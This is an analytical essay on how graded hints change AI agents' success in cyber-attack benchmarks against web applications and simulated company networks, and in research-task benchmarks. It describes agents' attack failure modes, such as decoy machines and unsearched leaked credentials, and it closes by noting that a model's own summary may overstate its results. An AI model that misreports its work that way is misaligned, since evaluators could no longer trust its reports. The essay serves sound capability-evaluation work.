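OpenAI's plan mixed several kinds of help by telling agents where to go and in what order. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separated them more clearly. One part of the benchmark has 110 weaknesses in 15 web applications, and the other has eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. Each part has three levels of information, each adding to the one before.

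| Level | Web applications | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The address of the application | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Which pages have a weakness | A map of the network |
| 2 | The type of weakness on each page | Specific weaknesses, or places where login details have leaked |

The best of the six agents was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. At level 0, it succeeded on 16.1 per cent of the web targets and 31.7 per cent of the network targets. With more concrete hints, these rates rose to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. Liu, Dai and colleagues label these figures "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but each is an average over three attempts and so measures the success rate of a single attempt, unlike OpenAI's pass@12.

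On web applications, most agents improved substantially at level 1, by as much as 21.8 percentage points, while level 2 added less and helped less consistently. On networks, the map given at level 1 helped several agents only a little, and the clearer improvement came at level 2.

This fits how the agents failed without help. In web applications, they often stayed on the main pages and missed pages that a user reaches only after several actions. GPT-5.5 detected 35 per cent of the weaknesses two actions away from the starting page but only 11 per cent of those six actions away. Naming the right pages at level 1 removed this obstacle. Naming the type of weakness at level 2 helped less, perhaps because an agent on the right page can try the common types itself.

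A network map removes much less of the difficulty. It shows which machines exist, but 113 of the 156 were decoys that played no part in the intended attacks. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness they could use. In one network, they gained control of a company wiki but did not search it systematically for the login details that would have taken them further. A level 2 hint can include the location of login details, while a map doesn't even indicate that agents should search for them.

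The same hint level means different things in the two parts. For web applications, level 1 gives away the step at which agents most often fail, while for networks it mainly describes the surroundings. An agent that needs level 1 for a web application and level 2 for a network therefore isn't necessarily closer to success on the web application.

### How much of the gain came from the hints

Extra attempts can help nearly as much as these hints. GPT-5.5 found 28.2 per cent of the web weaknesses in three unaided attempts combined, compared with 33.0 per cent in an average attempt with hints. On the networks, the figures were 43.9 and 46.3 per cent. Two extra attempts gave about 70 per cent of the hints' benefit on web applications and over 80 per cent on networks. This matters when an attacker can try repeatedly, although three noisy attempts are more likely to alert a defender than one.

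The results of each attempt depended heavily on luck. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web weaknesses in its three unaided attempts, but it found 14 of them only once. On one network, its attack on a service failed in one attempt, when it used a ready-made tool, and succeeded in another, when it wrote its own code.

Scoring may also have inflated the gain at level 1 in web applications. Agents got credit only for the 110 weaknesses on the list. Unaided agents sometimes found real ones that were not on it, including a previously unknown flaw that GPT-5.5 discovered in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows. From a hint that names the listed pages, an agent learns both where the weaknesses are and which ones count, so some of the improvement at level 1 could come from spending less time on findings that didn't count. An evaluator could check this by also counting valid findings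 outside the list at every level.

Even with the more concrete hints, GPT-5.5 failed on two-thirds of the web targets and more than half of the network targets, so its unaided failures are only limited evidence that it lacked the information in the hints. Dividing 16.1 by 33.0, as in the formula for unaided success, gives an unreliable estimate that GPT-5.5 found the right page and type of weakness unaided in about half of the cases where it mattered. The calculation is reliable only for one weakness at a time, and both rates are averages over 110 different weaknesses.

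The step limit may have contributed to the remaining failures. An agent had 150 steps for each web application, and the applications averaged about seven listed weaknesses, so even an agent that knew where all of them were had only roughly 20 steps for each. Testing one weakness per attempt at the top hint level would show whether the agent lacked skill or ran out of steps.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of its network attempts for safety reasons, and Liu, Dai and colleagues left these out of its success rate. This is sensible when measuring ability, since a refusal doesn't show how close the agent was to the key insight. But a hint that spells out an attack may cause more refusals than a vague one, so an evaluator should publish the number of refusals at each hint level.

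The levels follow the design of CyberGym, a benchmark that Zhun Wang and colleagues released in 2025. In CyberGym, an agent gets the source code of a program with a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. At the lowest of the four levels, the agent gets only the code. The next level adds a description of the flaw, the third adds a record of where the program crashed, and the highest adds the developers' fix.

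AgentCyberRange borrowed CyberGym's principle of adding information step by step, but its highest level reveals less. CyberGym's highest level includes the repair, which usually shows exactly which lines were wrong. This comes close to stating the crux and leaves the agent to construct the input. In the web part of AgentCyberRange, an agent at the highest level still has to work out which part of the page is vulnerable and how. Failures at the two highest levels therefore mean different things.

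### Research tasks

In the cyber tests, agents given enough information could often complete the task. In research tasks, however, an agent may have the right idea and still need a long series of experiments to make it work.

*InnovatorBench* (2025) tests agents on research into language models, such as preparing training data and designing the rewards used in training. In one comparison, agents received the true solution as a hint but could still fail to implement it. As in ResearchGym, these failures came from execution rather than a lack of ideas. A useful series of hints would therefore help with the implementation rather than make the idea more and more explicit. It could first supply the experimental settings and then a working version of the hardest component.

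An agent may also have learned the right idea in training. Suppose an evaluator asks several models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. Only the newer models were trained on text about the human method. They do better than the older models but still fall short of the human result.

Knowledge from training is a kind of hint in this example, but the evaluator does not control it. The newer models may do better because they know the method, because they are more capable in general, or both. The evaluator could separate these effects by giving the older models a description of the method and testing the newer ones on a method published after their training ended. Asking the newer models to describe the method before they start would also help, since a model that has read about a method may remember only part of it or not think to use it.

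A model can improve a training method by adjusting many small details without getting closer to the insight behind a better one. If one of the older models achieves 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, it has not necessarily come 15 per cent of the way to the researchers' idea. To judge how close it came, someone has to read what the model tried and not just its own summary, which may overstate the results.
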